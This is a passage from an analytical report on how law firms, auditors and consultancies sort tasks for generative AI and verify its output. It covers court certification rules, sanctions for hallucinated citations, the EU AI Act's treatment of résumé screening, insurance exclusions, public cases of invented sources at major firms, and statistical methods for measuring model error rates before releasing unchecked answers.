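The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. It includes separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, court submissions, "consequential uses" and systems with authority to act. One stated aim is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands" (Katz, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, 2026). The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules (Captain Compliance,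 *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026), but they describe for firms how bar leaders expect existing duties to apply.

Their advice on fees may affect checking more than their advice on verification does. Lawyers should not bill clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, but they can bill for checking. A firm that charges by the hour therefore loses revenue for the hours the model saves but gets paid for V, so it has less reason to use the model and little reason to skimp on checking. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving and pays for the checking itself. The ABA's opinion limits that saving, because charging the old fixed fee for much quicker work may be unreasonable.

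Bar associations have moved towards firmer limits because of software agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* ties the need for supervision and verification to how autonomous the system is. Under a stricter Florida Bar proposal, agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). Those tasks would stay with lawyers even if an agent became better at them, which a firm that sorted tasks only by cost would find hard to justify.

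### A duty that covers every filing

Courts have mostly preferred one rule for all filings. On November 20, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, published a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations in filings that use AI. If they break it, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, decide or dismiss the appeal, or order payment (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page lists January 1, 2027 as the effective date of its new local rules.

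Other courts have drawn the line in different places:

| Court | Does the rule apply to filings made without AI? | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | No | Certify that a human verified authorities and quotations |
| One federal judge in Colorado | Yes | Certify whether anyone used AI and, if so, that a human reviewed the AI's text |
| Connecticut state courts | No | Verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced |
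| New York state courts | No | Review the paper carefully, with no duty to disclose AI use |

In Colorado, the U.S. District Court's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign. A litigant called such an order "legislating from the bench", but the judge rejected the objection (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Connecticut's judges threaten sanctions that can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. New York's rule took effect on June 1, 2026 (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has*, 2026).

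A uniform rule makes more sense for court filings than for office work in general. A judge can't see which tool a lawyer used or how well it performs, and looking up a citation is quick. An invented case also burdens people who had no say in the lawyer's choice, since opposing counsel has to search for it and the judge has to deal with the consequences.

It is unclear whether requiring a signature improves checking, since lawyers already had to verify their filings. The Tenth Circuit's clerk acknowledged this duty when the court proposed the rule in September, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered its own rule but did not adopt it. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers of their existing duties and warned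 that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

Someone who has only skimmed a brief can still sign a certificate, but the signer cannot then claim not to have known about the duty. The September proposal also asked a human to verify the legal analysis. This is much more work than looking up cases, but it can also catch real cases cited for the wrong point.

A firm can combine the two approaches fairly easily. It can check research notes as much as the tool and the task require, while anything that passes from the notes into a filing needs the full check. But staff have to know which passages a model wrote, which is difficult if people have copied text between documents for months.

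### What the sanctions come to

A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99, the smallest of the recent sanctions, for filing several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. One more cent would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A cent makes no real difference to the payment, so the notice presumably mattered more than the money.

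Many of the other sums are in the low thousands. The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 in February 2026 and sent its order to the state's disciplinary authorities, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports. A New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Loudon (2026). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

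The total can be much higher. In an Oregon case, the judge ordered one lawyer to pay $80,000 in attorney fees and about $15,000 in fines, and a second to pay $14,000 in fees, according to ABA Journal. The judge also dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiff cannot bring it again.

In the earlier court-brief example, the model was wrong 20% of the time, a check cost 400, and checking paid if an error cost more than about 2,400. On those figures, a lawyer who considered only a fine of $999.99 would file the brief without checking it. A fine of $5,000 would justify the check only if the chance of being caught and fined were above about 48%. As models improve, the same fine gives a firm less reason to check. If the model were wrong just 2% of the time, an error would have to cost about 22,400 before checking paid. None of the smaller sanctions reaches that figure, and the $95,000 in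 the Oregon case would justify a check only if the chance of receiving it were above about 24%.

The formula also leaves out other consequences for lawyers, who have to explain themselves to the judge, see their names in the press, and risk their licence if they are referred for discipline. A federal judge in Mississippi barred two lawyers from appearing in the district for two years, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations*. For a lawyer who practises mainly in that district, such a ban would cost far more than a fine.

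Even so, some lawyers repeat the mistake after being caught. A bankruptcy court had already caught one of the Mississippi lawyers earlier in the year. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a lawyer fined for a second set of invented citations had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950. Two repeat offenders are little evidence of how many lawyers a first fine deterred. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who counts such cases worldwide, told the ABA Journal that they decreased in 2026, and credits greater awareness and better models. Sanctions may have raised awareness, but his count can't show how much of the decrease came from awareness and how much from better models.

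The effect of a penalty depends on who pays it as well as its size. When a judge fines the individual lawyer, the penalty reaches the person who decided how carefully to check, which narrows the gap between worker and firm in the model of Huang and colleagues. Some orders require changes at the firm instead. A federal judge in Maine imposed no fine but told a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

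None of these sums measures the client's loss. Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief* reports that the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a faulty brief in an appeal against a murder conviction. The client in such an appeal may face decades in prison. Some penalties fall on the client. If the Tenth Circuit treats an argument as waived because a lawyer did not verify a citation, the client loses the argument and has to sue the lawyer to get anything back.

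### Résumés and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It allows "high-risk" uses subject to detailed requirements, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots that deal with the public, and leaves most uses alone. An annex lists the high-risk areas, which include education, credit scoring and employment. The employment entry covers software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

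Anand and Wu, by contrast, put résumé screening among the tasks where errors cost little. An example with invented figures shows how both can be right. Suppose 5% of a model's rejections are mistakes, and a recruiter who rereads the rejected résumés catches 80% of those mistakes, at a cost of 5 per résumé. Wrongly rejecting a candidate costs the firm perhaps 50, because other good candidates remain. Rereading then saves the firm 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2 per résumé, less than the 5 it costs.

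The mistake might deprive the candidate of a one-in-ten chance of a job worth 10,000 more than the alternative, an average loss of 1,000. If the firm counted that loss, rereading would save 40 per résumé.

The second figure overstates the harm to applicants as a group, because somebody else gets the job. Random mistakes mostly move the loss from one candidate to another. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a model that marks applicants down for career breaks will reject the same people at every employer that uses it. The Act's preamble gives the risk of continuing past discrimination as a reason for listing recruitment.

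The Act exempts a listed use if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work or prepares for a human assessment. Software that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate them, can't use the exemption. The steps of a recruitment therefore fall into different classes:

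| What the model does | Likely class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicate applications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Translates résumés for a recruiter who reads them all | Exempt | Preparation for a human assessment |
| Polishes a recruiter's finished interview notes | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Copies qualifications into a spreadsheet that recruiters filter | Doubtful | An omission can decide who gets an interview |
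| Scores, ranks or rejects applicants | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and profiles them |

In the fourth row, if the model misses a degree listed on the second page and the recruiter filters for degrees, nobody will read that résumé. The software did only clerical work, but its mistake caused the candidate to be rejected. A provider that considers a listed use exempt must document why, and an exemption is hard to justify for a tool whose omissions directly affect which candidates the filter removes.

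An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell candidates it is using the system. A firm may also take on the heavier duties of a provider if it turns a general chatbot into a screening tool, which a manager could do by pasting fifty résumés into a chat window and asking for the best five.

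Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. An employer that ignores the rules can be fined even if every decision was right. If it follows them, it owes nothing under the Act for rejecting the best applicant. Because the fines don't depend on the number of errors, they can't be used as L in the formulas.

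The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the rules on listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Many guides written in 2024 and 2025 give only the original date, so employers should take their deadline from the Act as amended.

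### Auditors and materiality

Auditors work with a formal error tolerance. They give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no *material* misstatement, meaning one that could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at about 5% of pre-tax profit, or 1 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of 20 million. If a model misread 200 of that company's invoices by 500 each, the total error would be at most 100,000, well below the limit. Overlooking a single debt of 3 million would exceed it. The tolerance depends on the total amount and on investors' interests, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide to whether the accounts are materially wrong. Small errors can still be material, for instance if they conceal fraud.

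Regulators have mostly applied existing standards to AI. In a July 2024 staff paper on its talks with audit firms, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that the firms' staff remained responsible for the work. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025, including advice on documenting how a tool works and how auditors used it. In a review published alongside the guidance, the council found that the six largest firms could describe how they approved automated tools but did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

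### When the insurer will not pay

Professional liability insurance pays when a client sues over bad work, usually above a deductible that the firm pays itself. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These mainly concern injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, because general liability policies rarely cover professional advice. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability. It excludes claims that arise from almost any use of AI, including claims over a firm's inadequate AI rules or training. The existence of these exclusions does not show how many firms have them in their policies, so each firm has to check its own.

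The effect on checking can be large. Take the faulty brief that costs 50,000, of which 48,000 falls on the client, and suppose that the client sues successfully if the rules allow it. The firm has a deductible of 10,000, and its other figures stay as before:

| Who ends up paying the client's 48,000 | Firm's own loss | Check if the model errs 20% of the time? | Check if it errs 2% of the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
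| The client, who does not sue | 2,000 | No | No |
| The insurer, above the deductible | 12,000 | Yes | No |
| The firm, because the policy excludes AI | 50,000 | Yes | Yes |

With the better model, only the firm without cover has a financial reason to check. An exclusion can therefore encourage care, but it can leave the client worse off, because a small practice may not have 48,000 to pay. Insurers could encourage the same care and protect the client by covering AI errors only if a named person checks each filing.

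A few insurers sell cover for AI errors instead of excluding them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the model before setting a price, so a firm that wants the cover needs to know how often its tool is wrong.

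## Cases in which the sorting failed

Outsiders have caught several firms using invented sources even though those firms already had an AI policy, which in some cases covered the task that went wrong. These cases may show at which step the sorting failed. They are not a representative sample, because a case usually becomes public only when someone outside the firm finds the error and has a reason to report it.

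### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion contained hallucinations, including quotations that don't appear in the cases it cited. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represent companies on the other side, found the errors. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, wrote to the judge to apologise.

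Sullivan & Cromwell gives its lawyers access to generative AI only after they complete two training modules, and it tracks who has done so, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also requires lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently before anything goes to a court or a client (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

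The firm had therefore sorted the task much as it would have using the cost formulas, allowing lawyers to use a model for help with a motion as long as a lawyer checked the result. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the rules. The firm's ordinary citation review, which applies whether or not anyone used AI, also missed the errors.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections to the motion and several related documents, including fixes to wrong page references and volume numbers. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm said some were clerical errors unrelated to AI, so there were fewer hallucinations than corrections.

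Even so, given the number of errors, the reviewers seem to have barely checked the citations. If 20 of the errors came from a model and the reviewers had caught 90% of such errors, the original draft would have contained about 200 of them. The urgency of the motion may be one reason nobody opened the cases.

Dietderich took responsibility and called the opposing lawyers to thank them. The firm reviewed its other filings in the case, said it found no further AI errors, and is considering whether to strengthen its training and review. More training seems unlikely to help much if the lawyers involved had already completed modules warning them about invented citations. They may not have, because a lawyer who used a public chatbot could have bypassed the training requirement.

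Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller's own lawyers apologised to a federal judge in Washington for not catching hallucinated content from another firm on the same side, Law360 reports. Lawyers probably read an opponent's citations more suspiciously than a colleague's.

### A supervisor's late additions at Butler Snow

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prisoner sued the former head of the state's prison system. Butler Snow, the law firm defending the official, filed two motions in May 2025 that contained five false citations. In her *Sanctions Order* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama explained how the citations got into the motions.

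Almost two years earlier, in June 2023, Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers that AI output could look perfectly researched and still be wrong. Anyone who wanted to use AI for research needed written permission from the head of their practice group and had to check the results by traditional methods. William Lunsford, who led the group handling the case, said that nobody had asked him for permission.

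Matthew Reeves, Lunsford's deputy, had first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and his son's choice of college. He then used it at work for background on witnesses and for a survey of prison policies. In May 2025 he asked it for cases to support two legal points and put the results into the draft motions without looking them up. He had moved step by step from questions where a mistake does little harm to one where a court would rely on the answer, and ChatGPT gave no warning that the risk had increased.

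William Cranford, who had written the drafts, signed and filed both motions. He checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors but not for accuracy, because he didn't normally check citations from his supervisors. Lunsford did not review one motion. He scanned the other and approved it within about 15 minutes, paying little attention to the cited authorities because Reeves had already reviewed it.

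The group expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. Lunsford said this had worked for more than a decade and that he knew of no earlier case of Reeves adding a citation without verifying it. Most additions came from the group's previous briefs, so checking them again would usually have wasted time. The convention became unsafe when one partner started taking citations from a chatbot without Cranford's knowledge.

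After the errors came to light, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, to review the group's work. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Five false citations among roughly 2,400 is about one in 480, so a random check of 100 would have had only about a 19% chance of finding one. If that check had found none, Butler Snow might reasonably have concluded that its policy was working.

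Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), she cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason to impose more than a fine on the lawyers.

Butler Snow had received more than $40 million from the state since 2020, according to *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025), so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. The firm called the events unacceptable and promised a new procedure. Somebody must now confirm that each authority exists, is accurate and is relevant before any document goes to a court. This rule is better than the old one because it applies to every citation, so it works even when nobody knows that a colleague has used a model.

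### Deloitte's reports for governments

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind the rules for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about the references. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist. The report also gave a real article the wrong title. According to the journalist, that article argued against overly restrictive conditions on benefits, but the report used it to justify software design principles.

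According to letters the department later released, Deloitte had presented a business case for using AI to analyse the system's code, and the department had agreed to specific tools for that step. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI for two smaller steps, summarising a court case and completing and formatting citations. Deloitte confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors.

Formatting a citation rearranges information the writer already has, and mistakes are easy to see. Completing one means supplying a missing year, journal or page number, which a model without access to the source has to guess. Anyone who classed both tasks as "formatting" would have rated the work as far safer than it was.

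The department demanded the last instalment back, and Deloitte refunded it. The A$97,587 refund was about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The $290,000 in the headline *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) is the value of the whole contract in US dollars. The department also objected that Deloitte's staff had first described the problem as poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI.

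After a review led by its chief risk officer, Deloitte said that the corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. Its chief executive in Australia later apologised in an October letter to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

A month later the Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported a similar problem in a 526-page health staffing plan, for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. The plan cited one to support its claim that retention payments cost less than recruiting and training new staff. Martha MacLeod, listed as a co-author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the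 financial data for one.

Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said that AI "was not used to write the report" and had helped with only a small number of research citations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The province's health department also defended the work, saying that the false citations did not affect its main value, a model for forecasting staff needs.

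Deloitte's defence may be true in both countries, but if removing a study changes nothing, the recommendation didn't depend on that study. Perhaps staff wrote the claim first and then looked for something to cite, as Reeves did with his two legal points. A model is risky for this because the request already contains the desired answer. It can easily make up a plausible title when asked for a paper showing that retention payments save money. A search of a library catalogue might have shown that no such paper existed, which the client would have wanted to know.

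Consultants also face less outside discipline than lawyers. A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, and the regulator oversees only the accounting firm, according to Ricochet. The province, however, now requires bidders for its contracts to say whether they intend to use AI, and it can audit that use, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

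### A Wellington report with ordinary mistakes

A third Deloitte case, in New Zealand, is much less clearly linked to AI. In November 2025 Deloitte told Wellington's city council in a NZ$435,000 report that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. The firm had counted some current employees again as vacant roles, used three-year-old employment data and counted part-time staff at full-time salaries. Council papers put a more accurate figure at 284, before allowing for other possible errors.

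Wong (2026) reports in *Mayor* that the mayor, Andrew Little, said on the radio in September 2026 that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". Little didn't say which parts or how he knew. Deloitte stood by the report and said that it uses AI tools where appropriate, with a person signing off the analysis and conclusions.

Double-counting is a very common spreadsheet error, and no public information connects the one in this case to an AI model. Even if AI wrote all the text, a person might have made the counting mistake before the writing began, so the case isn't evidence that Deloitte sorted its tasks badly. The PSA (2025), a union, pointed out a disclaimer in the small print that readers should validate the assumptions and not rely on them for decisions. This disclaimer does little for a client who commissioned the report to help make a decision.

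### Research that firms publish themselves

Consultancies also write uncommissioned reports to show their expertise and attract clients. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that appeared to contain many hallucinations, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026).

The next month, PwC was caught publishing false footnotes and invented sources in four Middle East reports on AI and electric vehicles. One report cited a PwC survey for the claim that 70% of the region's chief executives expected generative AI to reshape their business, but the article in the footnote never mentioned the survey. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, notes that PwC's US head was warning companies against misusing AI in the same week. EY, the fourth big accounting firm, had been caught earlier.

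GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, flagged the errors in PwC's reports. It benefits from publicity about such errors, and those by famous firms attract the most. This probably affects which reports it examines more than whether its findings are right, since anyone can look up a footnote. The *Financial Times* checked them and confirmed the errors.

One of PwC's footnotes had a web address ending in a tag that identified ChatGPT as the source of the link, so somebody probably copied the link from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report or that the linked page was false. The invented sources are much stronger evidence of careless work.

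Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports a November 2026 accusation that a major Accenture research paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. An invented case study is worse than a bad reference, because a reader may copy what the fictional company supposedly did.

### Which step failed

Firms usually explain these failures by saying that staff broke the rules, as Dietderich and Deloitte's Australian chief executive did. This explanation is correct but incomplete for Sullivan & Cromwell, whose rules required a check that would have exposed the false citations. A detection rate also has to include the times when nobody checks, so a firm can put a task in the right category on paper but overestimate how reliably its staff will catch errors. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of false citations when they look them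 up, but look them up in only 80% of filings. The real detection rate is 76%, slightly below the 79% that made checked delegation the cheaper choice in the court-brief example.

Misjudged stakes better explain the failures in the published research. A white paper resembles marketing, where a dull sentence does little harm, so a firm could sensibly let a model draft much of it. Errors in the footnotes are more harmful because any reader can check them. In an invented example, checking 50 footnotes costs 500, a fifth of reports contain a false source, and the check catches 90% of those. Under the rule V < pq(L − R), the check is worthwhile if a false source costs at least about 2,800 more when it becomes public than when the firm fixes it beforehand. For a firm that sells advice on AI, one embarrassing article must cost more than that. It seems more likely that nobody considered the question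 than that someone did the calculation and chose to skip the check.

Butler Snow's motions were routine too. Both sides agreed that the prisoner would have to give evidence and disagreed only about when. Reeves wanted cases to support points that lawyers make every week, so real ones would have been easy to find.

A citation can tolerate much less error than the claim it supports. One of the papers that Deloitte appears to have invented in Canada was cited for the claim that respiratory therapists had felt more stress during the pandemic. Few people would dispute that claim, and a small error in it would hardly have changed the staffing plan, but the press still reported on the nonexistent paper.

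Deloitte's Australian report is the clearest case of sorting that overlooked steps within a job. The client and the consultants had agreed where to use AI, but the known errors came from two steps that probably seemed too minor to discuss. The errors in Deloitte's Canadian report also came from the citations, if the firm's account is right. Butler Snow's policy covered lawyers who wanted to use a chatbot for research, but it had no procedure for text that a supervisor supplied late in the editing.

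These explanations overlap, because nobody checks a step that nobody has thought about. More of the well-documented cases come from overlooked steps than from misjudged documents. Sullivan & Cromwell is the main exception, because its manual covered citations explicitly.

In nearly all the cases except Wellington's, the firms would have found the errors if somebody had opened every cited source before the document went out. This check would have cost little. If the Canadian plan had 300 references and each took five minutes, the check would have taken 25 hours and cost C$7,500 at C$300 an hour, less than half a percent of the fee.

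### Counting the failures

Courts provide the best count of failures because judges write about them. Above the Law reported in April 2026 that Damien Charlotin's worldwide count of such failures had passed a thousand. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports 1,333 entries in what is presumably the same database, up from around 90 a year earlier, an average of about 24 new entries a week.

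Some of that growth may have come from judges and opponents looking harder, and from more people reporting cases once the database was well known. Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves or lawyers in small practices, so the total is weak evidence about large firms. Charlotin has said that cases decreased in 2026, but a cumulative total still grows when new cases arrive more slowly.

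A failure rate is also hard to calculate because the number of filings that lawyers have produced with AI is unknown. A Thomson Reuters survey that Wilbur cites found that 63% of lawyers had used AI at work but only 12% did so regularly. Butler Snow's review provides one of the few available ratios, two faulty motions for about 330 filings, or about 0.6%. The firm did the review only because the mistake had already happened, so the rate for lawyers in general could well be lower.

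A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people suggests that the conditions for such errors are widespread. More than half of employees admitted hiding their use of AI or presenting its output as their own work. About two-thirds said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said AI had led to mistakes in their work.

These are percentages of people, not documents, so an employee who once accepted a model's wording for a birthday message could give the same answer as one who never checks anything. Unchecked use is also not always a failure, since checking the tagline in the earlier example cost more than it saved. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in alarming figures, although university researchers wrote the survey.

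Hidden use of AI is probably the more damaging habit for a firm that relies on review. Cranford, who read for grammar, said he did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. A reviewer who thinks a careful colleague found the sources will check the style and argument but won't look up a case with a normal name. Rules that punish any use of AI may make this worse by giving staff a reason to conceal it.

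Poor AI work also circulates inside firms without reaching a client. Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, call AI-generated material "workslop" when it looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients spent an average of almost two hours dealing with each incident.

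In the cost formulas, the sender avoids V and the colleague bears both V and R. The firm loses whenever the sender saved less than those two hours, but the sender still gains. This is the conflict between worker and firm that Huang and colleagues modelled, with a co-worker bearing part of the loss. However, the figures depend on recipients' impressions. People can mistake a colleague's own bad writing for a model's, and they probably remember the worst examples best.

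### Errors that leave no record

The time it took outsiders to find the errors varied greatly with who was reading:

| Document | Who found the errors | Time from release to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Opposing lawyers | About a week |
| Butler Snow's first motion | Opposing lawyers | About a week |
| Deloitte's report in Australia | An academic | About seven weeks |
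| Deloitte's plan in Canada | Journalists | About six months |

An opponent in a lawsuit has a strong reason to read every citation and usually a deadline for doing it, but nobody has that job for a consultancy's report. In the Australian case, an academic who knew the field found the errors, and in the Canadian case, The Independent asked the supposed authors whether the papers were real. Consultancies' errors may therefore go undiscovered much more often than lawyers' errors, so the small number of public cases does not show that consultancies' checks work better.

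Some kinds of error are also more likely to become public than others. Almost all the public cases involve invented sources or quotations, which an outsider can prove false in a few minutes. An omitted contract or a badly weighed risk is much harder to trace to a model, as in the argument over Wellington's report. If newer tools invent fewer sources but still misread real ones, the number of public cases could fall much faster than the number of harmful errors.

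Errors that a firm's own reviewers caught are missing as well, and they are the cases in which the sorting worked. If Cranford had looked up Reeves's citations, he would have deleted them and the episode would have ended there. A firm that caught a hundred errors and missed one looks the same from outside as a firm that caught none and missed one, although their detection rates are about 99% and zero. Only the firms could tell the difference, and only if they recorded their reviewers' corrections.

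## Sorting by measured error rates

A firm that records its reviewers' corrections can measure how often the model errs on each kind of task and sort the tasks accordingly. The cost formulas give the error rate below which a check costs more than it saves. The firm must then determine whether its model's error rate is below that threshold, which usually requires grading many of the model's outputs.

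### How many outputs to grade

If experts carefully grade 100 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the model could still have an error rate of 2%. A model with that error rate gets 100 in a row right about 13% of the time.

If the true error rate is p and errors are independent of each other, the chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, a firm needs a sample so large that a model exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

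(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Limit on the error rate | Outputs to grade if none is wrong | Outputs to grade if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

When the sample is clean, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

Good models often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 correct outputs in a row. A firm should therefore decide in advance on the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. If it keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

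In the court-brief example, filing a brief unread made sense if the error rate was below about 0.9%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 335 graded briefs with none wrong. If a faulty brief cost 500,000, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%, and the firm would need about 3,400 briefs. A big litigation practice might collect 335 in a year or two, but hardly any could collect 3,400.

The graders also have to be better than ordinary reviewers. If they catch 90% of errors, finding none in a sample of 299 supports an upper limit of about 1.1% on the error rate. The Accenture staff caught 17% of omissions without highlighting, and at that detection rate the limit would be about 6%.

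### Letting experts set the threshold

A firm can often delegate part of a task even when the model's overall error rate is too high, by releasing only the outputs most likely to be right. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a procedure for identifying those outputs. It suits systems in which one model, the generator, writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer.

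The firm controls the score that counts as a pass and the number of attempts. An answer that passes within the allowed attempts goes out unread, and a person does the task if none passes. To choose the two settings, the firm works through these steps:

1. It decides on the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, how confident it wants to be, and a short list of thresholds and attempt limits to compare.
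2. It runs the workflow on randomly chosen tasks, gives each task one of the thresholds at random, and stops at the first answer that passes.
3. Experts grade the passing answers as right or wrong, by the standard they apply to their own work, until they have used up the grading budget.
4. For each combination of threshold and attempt limit, the firm calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. It approves the combinations for which this is very unlikely.
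5. It uses the approved combination that releases the most answers. If it approved none, people do every task.

The standard for "very unlikely" has to be stricter than usual because the firm tests many combinations at once, and a bad one could pass by luck. Cho and Sun tested 30 combinations, with a 5% limit on errors and 90% confidence. If they had tested only one, 45 correct answers in a row would have been enough to approve it. With their correction for multiple tests, approving a first combination takes at least 88 correct answers.

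The procedure guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the error rate among released answers is no higher than 5%. This holds even if the verifier's scores are meaningless, since a poor verifier only leads the firm to release fewer answers. But the guarantee covers only the average over all released answers, so the answers to one type of question could be wrong far more often.

Cho and Sun tried the procedure on 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as the growth of one division's sales in a particular year. The generator was a small, cheap model that got 54% of answers right at first and 89% after ten rounds of revision. Releasing everything would therefore have broken the 5% limit. They compared their procedure with the simpler approach of trusting an answer once the verifier had scored it highly several times running. On 1,000 questions kept aside for the test, the results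 were:

| When the answer goes out | Share of questions released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| After three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
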